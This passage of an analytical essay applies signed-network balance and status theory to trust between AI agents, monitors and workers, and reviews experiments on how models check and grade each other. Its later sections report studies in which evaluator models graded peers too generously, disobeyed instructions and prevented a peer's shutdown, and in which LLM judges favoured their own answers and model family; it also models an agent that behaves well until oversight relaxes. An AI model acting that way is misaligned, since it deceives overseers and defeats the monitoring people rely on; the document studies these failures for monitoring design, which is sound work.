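| Epinions (review site) | 119,070 | 701,569 | 83% | 65% |

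They found an exception on Bitcoin OTC, where loops of four with alternating positive and negative signs were rarer than expected by chance, although such loops are balanced. Hao and Kovács suggest that users may ignore the opinions of people they distrust instead of adopting the opposite view. If an AI agent did the same, the rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend would apply much less.

The stricter null model also has a weakness. If nine agents had begun as friends of a tenth and then turned against it one after another, out of loyalty to each other, the final signs would be the same as in the example with one monitor. Signs recorded at a single moment can't distinguish the two histories, so the null model would again show no excess balance, even though pressure toward balance had produced all the balance in this case.

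How triads are counted can change a result. Two studies of Slashdot disagreed about two of the four kinds of triad, and Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to links that ran both ways. Because of these links, a 2010 analysis by Jure Leskovec and colleagues had counted some triads several times, which gave 1,508,105 triads instead of 579,565. Counting each triad once reversed both disputed findings.

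### From triads to whole networks

The share of balanced triads is a poor guide to whether a whole network has two camps. *Mesoscale structures in signed networks* (Zhang, Boichak and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 networks, most of them social or political. It divided each into groups with two statistical methods that do not assume balance, and compared the share of balanced triads with the share of misplaced links. The triad share explained 18% of the variation in misplaced links with one method and less than 1% with the other. The methods may partly account for this weak relationship, because they look for groups whose members have similar patterns of links, not for the division that misplaces the fewest links.

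In the most common pattern, positive and negative links both tended to fall inside groups, which is not what balance theory predicts. At a Spanish high school, for example, students had most of their friends and most of their enemies in their own year, probably because those were the people they dealt with. AI agents that work in separate teams could easily show the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues generated artificial networks with most of the hostility inside the groups, a popular method that searches for balanced groups still returned balanced groups. Finding two camps with such a method is therefore weak evidence that they exist.

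Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence for balance is strongest for triads and weakest for whole networks, and that most of it is correlational. Imbalance among states rose and fell between 1946 and 1999 with no steady trend, although another analysis found the same system much closer to balance than it would be if the positive and negative signs of its ties were shuffled at random. Balanced triads of states tend to last longer than unbalanced ones, but unbalanced triads show little systematic tendency to become balanced.

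Vaccario and colleagues expect balance mainly where relations run both ways and can adapt, and seldom where they are one-sided, volatile or imposed from outside. If AI systems follow the same pattern, balance is unlikely among a monitor and the workers it checks, because a company assigns the monitor and the workers may have no view of it. Balance is more likely among rivals that bargain repeatedly and can choose their partners.

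### Checks for a claim about AI agents

Evidence that a group of AI agents tends toward balance should pass several checks:

1. **Count the links.** The study should give the numbers of positive, negative and missing links, so that readers can work out how much balance to expect by chance. It should also explain how it treats links that run one way. Gallo and colleagues treated one-way links as mutual, which would turn a monitor's distrust of an unaware worker into mutual enmity.

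2. **Measure both triads and the whole network.** Vaccario and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure of each kind. Researchers should also count triads of three mutual enemies separately, because strong and weak balance disagree about them.

3. **Use a null model that respects roles.** It should keep each agent's own numbers of friends and enemies and hold fixed any sign that comes from instructions. If the result depends on the null model, the study should say so.

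4. **Follow the signs over time.** Pressure toward balance means that agents repair unbalanced triads more often than they break balanced ones. Experimenters can test this directly with AI agents, because they can choose the starting signs and run the same group many times.

5. **Include a comparison without the third party.** In the example of A, B, M and R, roles set five of the six signs, so only the link between M and R can provide evidence. The test is whether M comes to trust R more often than it trusts a similar agent that has no quarrel with A and B.

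## What a positive or negative link between two AI systems means

Measures of balance take the signs of the links as given. The example of the workers A and B, the monitor M and the rival R has likewise relied so far on the assumption that a check counts as negative. But the first premise of the argument needs some fact about two systems that settles whether their link is positive, negative or absent. At least four kinds of fact could do this, and they can imply opposite signs for the same pair.

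### Role, attitude, behavior and goals

Suppose a company instructs M to examine every change A makes to its software. A has a clean record, and when asked, M predicts that the next change will be honest work. M still examines the change, finds nothing wrong and approves it.

| What the sign records | The fact about M and A | Sign of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned role | M has instructions to check A | negative, if checking counts as opposition |
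| Attitude | M expects A to be honest | positive |
| Behavior | M checks everything and blocks nothing | negative if checks count, positive if only obstruction does |
| Goals | Both work for the same company | positive |

Balance theory predicts that M will side with R under one of these readings and with the workers under the other. A researcher who records roles and one who records goals would therefore make opposite predictions about the same systems, and one of them could report that the theory was right whatever M did.

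The readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. M might suspect A of deception but still let its work through unexamined because M lacks the resources to check it. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) describes a line of theory that favors attitudes, in which trust is a mental state built on beliefs about the other's abilities and intentions, but the paper does not settle which reading to prefer. Attitudes are hard to observe in AI systems, however, and need not determine how those systems act. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) found that language model agents in repeated negotiations formed accurate trust in each other but left much of it unused when they voted.

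### Distrust is more than a lack of trust

The sign of a link also has to distinguish hostility from caution. Marsh and Dibben (2005), in *Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust*, put trust on a scale from −1 to +1, with a threshold above zero. Above the threshold, one agent trusts another enough to rely on it. *Untrust* falls between zero and the threshold and means some trust, but not enough for the task at hand. *Distrust* falls below zero and again means expecting harm. They used *mistrust* for trust that turns out to have been misplaced.

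The threshold depends on the situation. In their model, M relies on A if

U × I × T ≥ I × risk / (competence + T)

Here T is M's general trust in A, U is how much M stands to gain, I is how important the task is, and risk and competence are M's own estimates. Importance appears on both sides and cancels. If U is 0.9 and both T and competence are 0.5, the condition becomes 0.45 ≥ risk. M would then accept A's change to a help page, with a risk of 0.2, but check a change to the payment system, with a risk of 0.7, even though its general trust in A is positive and the same in both cases.

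Marsh and Dibben therefore class "trust, but verify" as untrust. eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?*, a chapter of Marsh's textbook, compares it to going home during an evening out to check whether the babysitter is drinking the whisky. By this definition, M's checks on the workers are not evidence of a negative link. At most, they show that M trusts the workers less than the task requires, and they may not show even that, because M has orders to check.

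### What one sign leaves out

One system can also trust and distrust another at the same time. M might rely on A's code, which has always worked, but disbelieve A's reports about its own tests, which have twice been false. Marsh and Dibben discuss an argument by the management researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so both can be high at once. People manage such relationships by depending on each other only where experience has been good.

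Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, give each link two numbers between 0 and 1, a degree of trust τ and a degree of distrust δ. From these they calculate the net trust, T = τ − δ, and the contradiction, U = τ + δ − 1. (This U has nothing to do with the gain in Marsh and Dibben's formula.) A signed network keeps only the sign of T:

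| What M knows about A | τ | δ | Net trust | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent code, some false reports | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A few small tasks, no trouble | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Excellent code, many false reports | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The top two rows both become a plus sign, although M has strong reasons for caution in one and hardly any information in the other. The bottom two both become a missing link, so a deeply divided opinion looks the same as no contact between the two agents.

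The lost information can matter to a whole group. Khanjanianpak and Lin simulated 1,000 simple agents, not language models, that adopted a neighbor's beliefs only if net trust was high enough and contradiction low enough. With the same positive requirement for net trust, the group could reach consensus or stay divided, depending on how much contradiction its members tolerated. A map of plus and minus signs would not have shown this difference.

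Recording a separate sign for each kind of task partly solves this problem. M's link to A would be positive for code and negative for reports, and the network for each kind of task could be tested for balance separately. But each network would have fewer links, and sparse networks are often balanced only because they lack loops.

### Trust as reduced checking

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trusting an agent as monitoring it less. Earlier work with games often treated cooperation itself as trust, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust leads to cooperation. Under the 2025 definition, two agents can cooperate in every round without trusting each other, if each checks every move the other makes. Because the definition depends only on behavior, applying it requires no access to an agent's internal state.

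Their model is a repeated game in which a player can check what its partner did, but each check lowers its payoff. A trusting player starts with tit for tat, checking its partner's last move every round and copying it. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently. The model also contains an exploiter, which cooperates until it has won this trust and then defects in every round. If the trusting player checks a quarter of the time, it catches the exploiter in about the fourth round of defection on average. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

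They then let successful strategies spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the trusting strategy was the most common one at intermediate checking costs. Making the trusting and exploiting strategies available raised cooperation at every checking cost they tried. Checking only occasionally also helped when players made mistakes. Between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection sets off retaliation, but a trusting player may never notice it.

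The definition distinguishes trust from its absence but does not define distrust, so a network based on it would have no negative links and would always be balanced. Frequent checking can't simply be treated as distrust, because agents also check for other reasons. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, note that even a reliable partner's work may deserve a check when mistakes would be serious. They gave seven language models 324 simulated collaborations and calculated the best choice at every step. In one group of 32 scenarios, the best choice was to skip the available test, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the models bought in all, 61 would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. An observer who took those tests for distrust would have recorded negative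 links when the models were only testing out of habit.

### An experiment with a price on checking

Chen dealt with such habits by comparing each model with itself. In the game, four agents are locked in a room and can leave only if one of them submits the right four-part password. Each agent knows one part, the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer. In every round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. The right password frees every survivor, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits, one agent dies at random. Agents start with four coins, and those that escape score the number they have left.

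Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth was a script, and Chen decided when it would answer wrongly. Nobody told the other agents when an answer was wrong, so they had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of an agent that had relied on the answer. In the baseline, the same model played without memory of earlier games.

Compared with this baseline, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3 when its teammate was consistently reliable, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar reductions. GPT-5.4-mini, which already checked little, went from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

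These totals cover the whole team. Chen also gives the share of checks aimed at the scripted teammate, and multiplying the two gives a rough count of the checks on that one agent per game:

| Model | Stranger | Always reliable | Wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
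| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A link can be called positive if a model checks another system less often than it checks a stranger, and negative if it checks that system more often. By this measure, the same early mistake led to links of different signs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the system that made it several times as often as a stranger, so their links to it were negative. The two Claude models still checked it less than half as often as a stranger, so their links stayed positive. When the system gave wrong answers in both of the first two games, the Claude models checked it about as often as a stranger, which means they had no link to it. The exact figures deserve little weight because the counts are small and Chen ran each condition with failures only ten times per model.

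Both models also checked more when a teammate began making mistakes after a good start. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus's checks on the whole team averaged 2.5 per game, nearly twice the level with a reliable teammate, and Sonnet's rose from 2.2 to 2.9. Both were still well below their baselines of about five. Chen describes the two Claude models as becoming more cautious again toward the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistakes. This description fits Opus better than Sonnet, whose total after a single early failure was the same as with a flawless partner.

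Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered as much as their number. After a teammate gave two wrong answers in a row, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at that teammate. When the two failures were four games apart, it directed only 24% there, even though one of them was more recent. An agent that only counted failures would not behave this way. Chen suggests that the models carry forward a short story about each teammate, and that two adjacent failures make a clearer story.

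GPT-5.1, which checked least, had the best score in all six conditions, from 3.8 coins with a reliable teammate down to 2.6 after three early failures. Flash had the worst score in all six. It checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 in the conditions with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. The ranking of the models in between depended on how reliable the teammate was. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 3.8 with a reliable teammate to 1.9 after two early failures, while Sonnet's fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. But the game is designed to penalize delay. Constant checking could well score better where delay does little harm and a single deception does severe harm.

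The experiment shows that one agent's trust in another can be measured and changes with experience. It does not establish distrust in Marsh and Dibben's sense, because the scripted teammate was wrong but never hostile, and the agents could have taken it for incompetent. The game also had no rival, so the experiment does not show how a model treats an agent that has quarreled with someone the model distrusts.

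### Why trust travels further than distrust

In balance theory, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) examined this rule in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* while looking for ways to predict whom users of the review site Epinions would trust. If M trusts A's judgment and A trusts R, M has some reason to trust R. But if M distrusts A and A distrusts R, M could draw either of two conclusions. M may think that A's values are the opposite of its own, so the agents A distrusts are probably trustworthy. Or M may think that A has poor judgment, and that an agent that even A distrusts must be worse. Guha and colleagues call the first approach multiplicative, because it multiplies the signs of the two links as balance theory does, and the second additive.

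The multiplicative conclusion, that an enemy's enemy is a friend, requires an enemy whose judgments are wrong more often than right. Suppose M thinks R is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and then learns that A considers R unreliable. If A is right about such things 90% of the time, M should lower the chance that R is reliable to 10%. If A is right only half the time, the chance stays at 50%, because A's opinion carries no information. If A is wrong 90% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. M can therefore extend trust to systems that any competent judge trusts, but should treat A's distrust as a recommendation only if A is consistently mistaken. Careless agents are not consistently mistaken, and neither is a competitor that condemns all its rivals, since its verdict would be the same whether R was reliable or not.

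When links run one way, multiplying their signs can produce the odder result that a system distrusts itself. This happens in an unbalanced loop, such as when M trusts A, A trusts B and B distrusts M. Guha and colleagues regarded this result as a side effect of the method, but still thought the multiplicative view had some philosophical merit.

"Propagation of Trust and Distrust" compared three treatments of distrust, using about 841,000 statements of trust or distrust by some 132,000 users. In each test, one statement was hidden and predicted from the rest. The first treatment ignored distrust, the second used a person's own distrust but disregarded the judgments of anyone that person distrusted, and the third multiplied signs along the whole chain. On a sample with equal numbers of trust and distrust statements, the most accurate method used the second treatment and was wrong 14.7% of the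 time. With the same settings, multiplying signs was wrong 18.0% of the time, no better than ignoring distrust. Multiplication sometimes did best under another method that gave less weight to long chains, so the evidence against it is not uniform. The chains could also have many steps, so the comparison does not cleanly test the two-step rule about enemies of enemies.

A shared enemy can still be a reason to cooperate. If M and R would both gain from A's failure, each can expect the other's help against A. That expectation rests on their goals and applies only where those goals coincide, so it gives M no reason to accept R's code without checking it.

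### A sign that could prove the theory wrong

Balance theory makes a claim about how positive and negative links change, so it needs signs that can change. Signs based on roles or goals usually can't, because people set these before the systems interact, so an experimenter can use them only as starting conditions. Attitudes can change, and asking a model what it expects of another system helps to interpret its behavior. But stated attitudes on their own may have no effect on which systems the model relies on.

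The most promising way to define a link is by behavior measured against a baseline. M's link to another agent, A, is positive if M checks A less than it would check a stranger doing the same task, with the same price for a check and the same loss from an error. If M would check both equally, there is no link. Extra checking only suggests a negative link, since M may doubt A's competence. Blocking A's sound work, withholding information from A or paying for protection against sabotage would be better evidence that M expects harm. The link from A to M needs its own measurement, because A may treat M quite differently.

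With signs defined this way, an experiment could disprove the prediction about M and R. In a version of Chen's game, M could have bad experiences with A and then see that A and R are at odds, before R has any record of its own. According to balance theory, M should then check R less often than it would check a stranger. If M judges A to be incompetent and draws the additive conclusion, it should check R more often than a stranger. If M disregards what A thinks, as the most accurate method did on Epinions, it should check R exactly as often as a stranger.

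## Monitors and monitored models: when trust runs one way

A worker may rely on its monitor while the monitor doubts the worker. Suppose worker A follows monitor M's corrections without checking them, and M examines A's work more closely than it would a stranger's. The link from A to M is then positive and the link from M to A is negative, so the argument's second premise, that signs are mutual, is false for this pair.

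Researchers often apply balance theory to one-way links by ignoring their direction, but a pair with two different signs then has no single sign to record. Cartwright and Harary instead counted such a pair as unbalanced, which implies that M should come to trust A or A should come to distrust M. Gallo, Saracco and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks*, tested this version of balance on real networks and found that it could not consistently explain the pairs they observed. They contrast it with status theory, which classifies every kind of pair the opposite way:

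| Links between A and M | Balance theory | Status theory |
|---|---|---|
| Each trusts the other | consistent | inconsistent |
| Each distrusts the other | consistent | inconsistent |
| A trusts M, M distrusts A | inconsistent | consistent |

### Signs as a ranking

*Signed Networks in Social Media* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) develops status theory from a remark by Guha and colleagues that a positive link need not mean friendship. A positive link can also mean "I think this person ranks above me", and a negative link can mean "I think this person ranks below me". A set of links is consistent if a single ranking fits all of them.

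To test a triad against status theory, we reverse each negative link and make it positive, so that every arrow points from a lower-ranked agent to a higher-ranked one. If the three arrows then form a circle, no ranking fits and the triad fails. Triads with a single one-way link between each pair come in 12 kinds, and *A Survey of Signed Network Mining in Social Media* (2015) finds that 8 of them pass. Six of the 12 are balanced when directions are ignored. Working through the list shows that status theory and balance theory agree on six kinds, since four satisfy both theories and two satisfy neither. Of the other six, four satisfy only status theory and two satisfy only balance theory.

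Two of the disagreements between balance theory and status theory matter for monitoring. If A trusts M and M trusts a senior monitor N, balance theory predicts that N will trust A, as the friend of a friend. Status theory puts N above M and M above A, so it predicts that N will distrust A. If M distrusts A and A distrusts R, balance theory predicts that M will trust R. Status theory, like the additive view of Guha and colleagues, predicts that M will distrust R even more than it distrusts A.

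### Evidence from three websites

Leskovec and colleagues compared the theories on Epinions, on Slashdot and in the votes by which Wikipedia's editors choose administrators. A vote for a candidate is a positive link from the voter, and a vote against is a negative one. In the last four rows, the figures in brackets show the share after shuffling the signs:

| | Epinions | Slashdot | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
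| Members | 119,217 | 82,144 | 7,118 |
| Links | 841,200 | 549,202 | 103,747 |
| Positive links | 85.0% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| Triads | 13,375,407 | 1,508,105 | 790,532 |
| No negative links | 87.0% (62.1%) | 84.0% (46.4%) | 70.2% (48.9%) |
| One negative link | 5.2% (32.1%) | 7.7% (40.6%) | 8.0% (39.5%) |
| Two negative links | 7.1% (5.5%) | 7.2% (11.9%) | 20.7% (10.6%) |
| Three negative links | 0.7% (0.3%) | 1.1% (1.2%) | 1.1% (1.0%) |

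These counts don't include the direction of links, and they fit weak balance. Triads with exactly one negative link were far rarer than chance on all three sites, but triads of three mutual enemies were not clearly rarer on any. The small differences in the last row are weak evidence, because shuffling doesn't account for users' different habits and the Slashdot figures include some triads several times.

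A snapshot of this kind can hardly distinguish between the two theories. *Negative Link Prediction in Social Media* (2014) reports that 92.3% of triads on Epinions fit balance theory and 94.7% fit status theory. On Slashdot, the figures were 93.0% and 93.4%. Most triads contain only positive links, and these fit both theories unless the links form a cycle.

Leskovec and colleagues therefore looked at the order in which links appeared, which they knew for Epinions and Wikipedia. Whenever one user linked to another, they searched for a third user, X, who already had a link with both. Each of these two earlier links could run in either direction and have either sign, which makes 16 situations. For each situation, they compared how often the new link was positive with how often its giver gave positive links overall and how often its recipient received them overall.

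"Signed Networks in Social Media" explains the need for two baselines with a soccer team whose members rate each other's skill. Suppose X has praised both A and B. B is then probably a good player, so A should be more likely to rate B above themselves than to rate a random teammate above themselves. But A is probably good too, so A should be less likely than a random teammate to rate B above themselves. Balance theory predicts only that A and B will be friendly. On Epinions, as expected, new links from A to B in this situation were positive more often than the links A usually gave and less often than the links B usually received.

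| Theory | Situations with a prediction | Correct against the giver's habit | Correct against the recipient's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Balance | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| Weak balance | 12 | 6 | 7 |

On Epinions, neither version of balance theory did better than chance, which would get about half of the situations right. Almost all of status theory's errors there came where both users ranked below X. In one of these situations, both users already trusted X, and the new link was more positive than the giver's links usually were, as balance theory predicts. On Wikipedia, status theory was right in 12 of the 16 situations against each baseline.

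### How often people return trust and distrust

Only 3 to 5% of the links were replies to an earlier link, but these replies are a direct test of the second premise. When people replied to a positive link, their own link was positive 97% of the time on Epinions and 95% on Wikipedia. When they replied to a negative link, theirs was still positive about 70% of the time on both sites, so they usually did not return distrust.

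Of the 41,371 answered links on Epinions, 2,396 formed pairs with opposite signs and 560 formed pairs of mutual distrust. If the answers had been unrelated to the earlier links, there would have been about 3,370 mixed pairs and 75 pairs of mutual distrust. Signs therefore matched more often than they would have by chance, but mixed pairs were still about four times as common as mutual distrust.

Third parties also affected the sign of the return link. On Epinions, it matched the sign of the first link 93% of the time when the first link belonged to a balanced triad, compared with 79% when the triad was unbalanced. Leskovec and colleagues conclude that balance matters more in the small part of these networks where people link to each other in both directions.

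### A monitor that ranks above its worker

If signs express authority or reliability, a monitor can distrust a worker that trusts it without making the relationship unstable. The same is true of a longer chain in which N checks M and M checks A, where each model distrusts the one it checks and trusts the one that checks it. This chain is consistent under status theory, which implies that N should distrust A as well. Balance theory has a worse implication for the company, that N should treat A as a friend because N distrusts M and M distrusts A.

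Status theory fits chains of oversight better than partnerships between equals. Two good programmers can rely on each other's code without contradiction, but status theory would have each of them rank the other higher. The behavioral definition of a link also depends on whether M checks A more than it would check a stranger, not on whether M considers itself better than A.

It also changes the test proposed for M and the rival R, in which M distrusts A and then sees that A and R are at odds. The two theories differ only for one direction of the quarrel:

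| What M observes | Balance theory | Status theory |
|---|---|---|
| R distrusts A | M trusts R more than a stranger | M trusts R more than a stranger |
| A distrusts R | M trusts R more than a stranger | M trusts R less than a stranger |

On Epinions, both cases matched status theory's predictions when compared with how the giver usually rates others. On Wikipedia, when a voter and a candidate had both opposed the same person, the voter was less likely than usual to support the candidate. An experiment with AI agents should therefore test distrust in one direction at a time. If M trusts R more in both versions, that would favor balance theory. If M's trust rises in one and falls in the other, the agents are treating distrust as a judgment of quality.

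### Balance when attacks run one way

In *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory*, Jean-Baptiste Joinet and Carlos Olarte extend the theorems about camps to hostility that need not be returned. They start from a single relation, "attacks", which can stand for criticizing, refuting or preying on. They then derive the friendly links: two agents are friends if exactly the same agents attack them. (In an alternative version, friends are agents that attack exactly the same targets.)

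Their main condition is that any two agents that share one target share all their targets. They compare this to two predators that hunt together, so that any new prey of one becomes prey of the other. They also assume that no agent attacks itself, and that every agent attacks at least one other and is attacked by at least one other. Under these conditions the network is weakly balanced. If all attacks are also mutual, it is strongly balanced.

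The proof considers the list of agents that each agent attacks. Two agents with a common target have identical lists, so any two lists are either the same or have no member in common. Every agent is on some list, so the lists divide the agents into groups. No agent can attack another in its own group. If x attacks both y and z, and y also attacked z, then x and y would share a target, so y would have to attack everyone on x's list, including itself, which is impossible.

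Like the earlier condition on shared enemies, this one rules out three mutual enemies, but it restricts one-way attacks less. If three agents each attack only the next one in a ring, no two share a target, so the condition holds and each agent forms its own group.

If a check counts as an attack, the condition fails when monitor M1 watches workers A and B while monitor M2 watches B and C, because the monitors share B as a target but only M1 watches A. A company might choose this arrangement to get a second opinion on B without paying for one on every worker. The condition would hold if both monitors watched all three workers, or if one of them stopped watching B. Even then, the other assumptions would fail in most oversight systems, because checks run only from monitors to workers.

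Despite this failure, the network is weakly balanced, with the groups {A}, {B}, {C} and {M1, M2}. Only M1 attacks A, only M2 attacks C, and both attack B, so no two workers have the same attackers and none of them are friends. Neither monitor has any attackers, so the monitors are friends.

Any network of attacks is weakly balanced under this definition of friendship, provided that no agent attacks itself. If x attacked its friend y, x would be one of y's attackers and therefore one of its own. So weak balance follows from how Joinet and Olarte derive the friendly links. Their condition also requires each agent's targets to form one complete group, whereas M1's targets are spread over two.

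Derived friendships are also a poor substitute for observed ones. A and B may have relied on each other's code for months, but the definition separates them because M2 also watches B. Researchers would have to measure the links between workers directly to find out whether agents with a common monitor become friends.

### Two monitors and a worker that all check each other

Companies may want monitors to check each other too. Suppose that M1 and M2 both check worker A and each other, and that A reviews the reports of both. If every check counts as negative, the three are mutual enemies. Strong balance classifies this triad as unbalanced, and a change to any one of its links would repair it:

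| Link that becomes positive | Resulting camps |
|---|---|
| M1–M2 | {M1, M2} and {A} |
| M1–A | {M1, A} and {M2} |
| M2–A | {M2, A} and {M1} |

Two of the three repairs put a monitor on the worker's side. Under weak balance, the triad needs no repair, and all three can keep checking each other indefinitely. These are inferences from the definitions, and no one has observed them in AI systems. The definitions don't make the three repairs equally likely, so the count doesn't imply that a monitor has a two-thirds chance of changing sides.

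Adding more monitors would not help. If three monitors and one worker are all mutual enemies, balancing the network takes at least two changes, and doing it with two always leaves two pairs of friends, one of which is the worker and a monitor. With still more monitors, balancing the network with the fewest changes splits the agents into two groups as evenly as possible, so the worker is still grouped with at least one monitor.

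The company could stop M1 and M2 from checking each other. If A also stopped reviewing their reports and relied on both, the only links left would be between A and each monitor. These links form no triad, and each fits a ranking with the monitor above A. But then nobody would notice if a monitor failed.

In all these cases, a check counts as a negative link. But if M1 and M2 check each other only because they are instructed to, and each expects the other to be honest, the link between them is positive and the triad is already balanced, with the worker in a camp of its own. The prediction therefore depends on what the monitors expect of each other and of the worker, and finding that out requires evidence about how models treat the systems they evaluate.

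### How models treat a peer they have to evaluate

Evidence suggests that a monitor can be too friendly to the model it monitors. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), by a team led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, used scenarios in which one model had to grade another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to protect the other.

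The evaluating model saw a record of its earlier work with the peer, which included a trust score. The score was 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. All eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their instructions in order to keep the peer running, for instance by grading it too generously, and they did so more often when the history was good.

In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials in one scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse such tasks openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. All seven models in the version Kahn describes gave even bad peers some protection.

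The neutral peer is the closest thing in this experiment to a stranger. Compared with that baseline, a good history made the evaluator's link to the peer more positive and a bad history made it more negative. But the evaluator was already lenient with the neutral peer. M could therefore distrust A, in the sense of being stricter with it than with a stranger, and still pass work that should fail. A company that relies on M needs to know how strict M is, but the sign of the link shows only whether M is stricter or more lenient with A than with a stranger.

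Other researchers later repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer history 50 times. In most scenarios, peer history shifted the rates in the same direction as before. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Song's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its original setup, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure therefore deserves less weight than the general pattern.

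The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models that the researchers compared did not protect the employee significantly more or less than an AI system with the same history. This counts against the idea that the models were siding with other AI systems, since a camp of AI systems opposed to people would have to treat the two differently.

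Leniency also varied with the model and its settings. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect their peers more, though not at every step in size. Allowing more reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Two copies of the same monitor could therefore treat the same worker differently if a company allowed them different amounts of reasoning.

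Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports several critics' doubts. Some think the results may reflect how the team built its scenarios, and that the models may have recognized they were in a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the behavior, since models learn from human data and people tend to protect each other. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute said it was safer to conclude that models "are just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive and that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome.

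Potter's reply is enough to justify recording a sign, because a behavioral definition doesn't depend on motive. It does not settle whether the same thing happens in ordinary use. Song's team ran one kind of scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools companies use to build agents, and according to Kahn, Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently protected its peer there too. But the situation was still invented, and the model read about its history with the peer instead of actually working with it. The experiment shows that a description of past relations can change how one model evaluates another, but not how often such relations arise unprompted.

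### Graders that favor their own model family

There is also evidence from grading, a more ordinary task in which no model faces a shutdown. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Writing better answers doesn't improve a model's result on this measure, because all eight models rank the same text.

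All eight models favored their own answers when ranking, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions used for this comparison. The bias was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

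For monitoring, it is more useful to know whether a model favors its relatives. Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four companies and found that judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. If both published figures are simple averages, a rough calculation suggests that judges favored a relative's answer almost as much as their own, ranking it about 1.2 places higher than judges from other families did, compared with about 1.4 places for their own.

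*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from different model families treated the same candidate, using older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No judge graded its own output. A candidate got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families.

Comparing how one judge treats different candidates would have been misleading. By that method, the Qwen judge seems to favor its family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Comparing different judges on the same candidate shows that both favor their families by 7.6 points. Likewise, a monitor that usually approves its own family's work may be biased, or the work may be good, and the only way to tell is to compare its verdicts with those of other monitors on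 the same work.

Much of the preference seems to come from familiar wording. Word fragments in text from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it as those in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, although they do not claim that familiarity caused the effect. This fits Ansari and colleagues' finding that judges favored their own answers without seeing any names.

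Not all models favor their own answers or those of their family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8% lower than other judges did, while Gemma and Llama judges gave theirs rates 3.8% and 2.6% higher. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored itself too harshly. A company has to test the particular model it uses as a monitor to know the direction of its bias.

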